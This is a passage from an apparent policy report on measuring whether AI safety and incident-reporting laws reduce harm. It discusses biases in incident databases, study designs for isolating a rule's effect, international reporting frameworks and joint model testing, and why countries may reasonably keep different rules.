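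Agreement between MIT's tracker and the AI Incident Database doesn't confirm the findings of either, because both contain the same events. The OECD's monitor collects its own entries, but it also depends on journalists and has drawn mainly on English-language news. If an AI assistant gives the same dangerous advice in Texas and in rural Indonesia, the Texan case is much more likely to appear in all three. A country may have many entries only because it has an active press, or a famous AI company whose mistakes interest foreign reporters.

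Trends over time have the same weakness. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users to 300 million, so incidents per ChatGPT user fell by almost half. A count can easily rise while the rate falls, though this example doesn't show that AI became safer, since many of the incidents involved other products.

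The databases are more useful as a warning system. One well-documented entry can show that a kind of harm is possible, and a sudden cluster of entries about one product is a good reason to investigate. The Code requires developers to check incident databases, police and media reports, and social media for incidents involving their models. This is sensible, but it makes the databases less useful for estimating how much the official reports miss. If a developer finds its incidents by reading a database, its reports will overlap heavily with that database even when both miss most of the harm.

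### Isolating the effect of a rule

Even perfect counts of harms wouldn't show that a rule caused the difference between two countries. Country A might have fewer harms than country B because it has more doctors, or because its people ask the assistant easier questions. Researchers have three main ways to separate a rule's effect from other causes, and they have tried each on privacy law, data breaches or access to AI.

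Suppose a company releases the same version of its assistant in two countries, and only one of them introduces a safety rule. Harms fall from 2.0 to 1.4 per 10 million conversations in the country with the rule, and from 1.5 to 1.3 in the other. The first country improved by 0.6 and the second by 0.2, so the best estimate is that the rule prevented 0.4 harms per 10 million conversations. This assumes that without the rule, both countries would have improved by the same amount.

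Companies can distort the comparison by applying the strictest rule everywhere. When the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main rights to consumers worldwide. If an AI developer did the same with a safeguard that only one country required, harms would fall equally in countries with and without the rule, and the rule would appear to have had no effect even though it had reduced harm in both. Delayed launches distort the comparison in the other direction. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July. EU users missed two months of early faults, so a comparison of each region's first months would have made European rules look better.

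Italy provided a natural experiment in 2023, when its privacy regulator's order led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about a month. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around the block also rose, so some people in Italy were probably still using ChatGPT. The study measured work rather than harm, but people getting around the block would also have complicated a comparison of injuries.

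US states adopted data breach laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had one with states that didn't yet. These laws require companies to tell people when their data has been stolen, which makes them a close precedent for incident reporting. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used complaints from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. The estimate depends on victims complaining at the same rate before and after a law took effect. If national companies notified customers in every state because one state required it, the comparison would also understate the laws' effect.

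The year between the Californian and New York laws is much less useful for comparison, because both laws cover largely the same developers, which release the same models in both states. The EU's timetable is a little better, because its high-risk rules apply to stand-alone systems such as hiring software eight months before they apply to AI built into regulated products. But hiring software and, say, lift controls cause such different harms that they make a poor comparison.

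Article 111 of the Act allows a more promising comparison. It exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Researchers could compare hiring systems released just before 2 December 2027 with those released just after. The main threat to this comparison is that companies will rush out products to beat the deadline. Those products might be worse than usual, which would make the rules look more effective than they are. Researchers can check for this by counting releases by month, since a surge in November would be a clear warning. The exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid significant changes, including ones that would make an old product safer.

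The simplest design compares the same product before and after a law takes effect. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) examined 1,084 online firms around the start of the GDPR, using the previous year to adjust for seasonal changes. Recorded page views and sales revenue from EU users fell by about 12%. However, the law also affected what firms could record, and some of the people who disappeared from the data had probably still visited the sites but refused to be recorded.

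An incident reporting law is designed to increase the share of harms that companies report. Suppose such a law cuts the true rate of harm from 2.0 to 1.4 per 10 million conversations and raises the share reported from 50% to 80%. The rate of reported harm would rise from 1.0 to 1.12 per 10 million. Critics could cite that rise as evidence that the law had failed, even though it had reduced actual harm by 30%.

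The product may also change around the same time as the law. If the health-advice company releases a new model in December and a law starts in January, a drop in harms could come from either. Randomly assigning users to the old or the new model would help separate the two effects. The company could also record what it changed because of the law and what it would have changed anyway, but its own interests could bias that record.

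All three designs need very large samples when harms are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction, researchers would need about 150 harms without the rule and 105 with it. At one harm per 10 million conversations, that means roughly 1.5 billion conversations in each country. Researchers could use far fewer conversations by sending the same few thousand test cases from accounts in each country and comparing the answers. This would show whether the rule had changed the product at all, and it doesn't depend on anyone filing a report, but it wouldn't measure injuries.

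No published study appears to have used any of these designs to estimate how an AI safety law affects serious harm. Most of the laws are too new, and the reports they generate are mostly secret.

### Steps towards common measurement

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, covering matters such as what happened, when, and who was harmed. The European Commission sought to align its draft guidance on Article 73 with the framework. If other governments did the same, researchers could at least tell whether two countries were describing the same kind of event, although companies could still differ in how willing they were to report.

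Under the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, introduced in February 2025, companies voluntarily answer a common set of questions about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. The answers describe companies' practices, so they can't show whether two companies' outcomes differ, though they could help explain a difference found by other means.

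National AI institutes have made more progress on testing. In their first joint exercise, in late 2024, institutes from the United States, the UK and Singapore tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered AI agents and ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check the automatic graders. Two countries could therefore publish different scores for the same model because their testers used different settings, or because the model is less safe in one country's language. Unlike separate national tests, joint tests with fixed settings can distinguish between these explanations.

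In September 2026, the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It is unlikely to produce comparable statistics, because governments tend to use crisis lines for a few exceptional events and keep the details private.

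### The case for keeping national differences

Countries can measure outcomes the same way and still set different rules, and they have good reason to, because the alternatives to an AI product vary between countries. A health-advice assistant that misses one emergency in 50 may do more harm than good where most people can phone a nurse for free, but it might save many lives where the nearest clinic is a day's walk away. A single worldwide limit on missed emergencies would be too lax for the first country or too strict for the second.

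Jurisdictions also disagree about values, and more data wouldn't settle which of them is right. The EU treats a breach of fundamental-rights duties as a serious incident, whereas California's definition focuses on catastrophes and bodily harm.

Differences between countries' rules are also useful to researchers. If every country adopted the same rule on the same day, nobody could compare people under the rule with people outside it, and a mistake in the rule would affect everyone at once.

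The strongest objection is the burden on companies. A developer that discovers a dangerous incident in 2027 may have to report it to New York within 72 hours, the EU within five days and California within 15 days, under three different definitions of a reportable incident. The delay while lawyers compare definitions could do harm. But governments could remove much of this burden by accepting the same initial report, with each jurisdiction's extra questions in an annex. They could do this without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.
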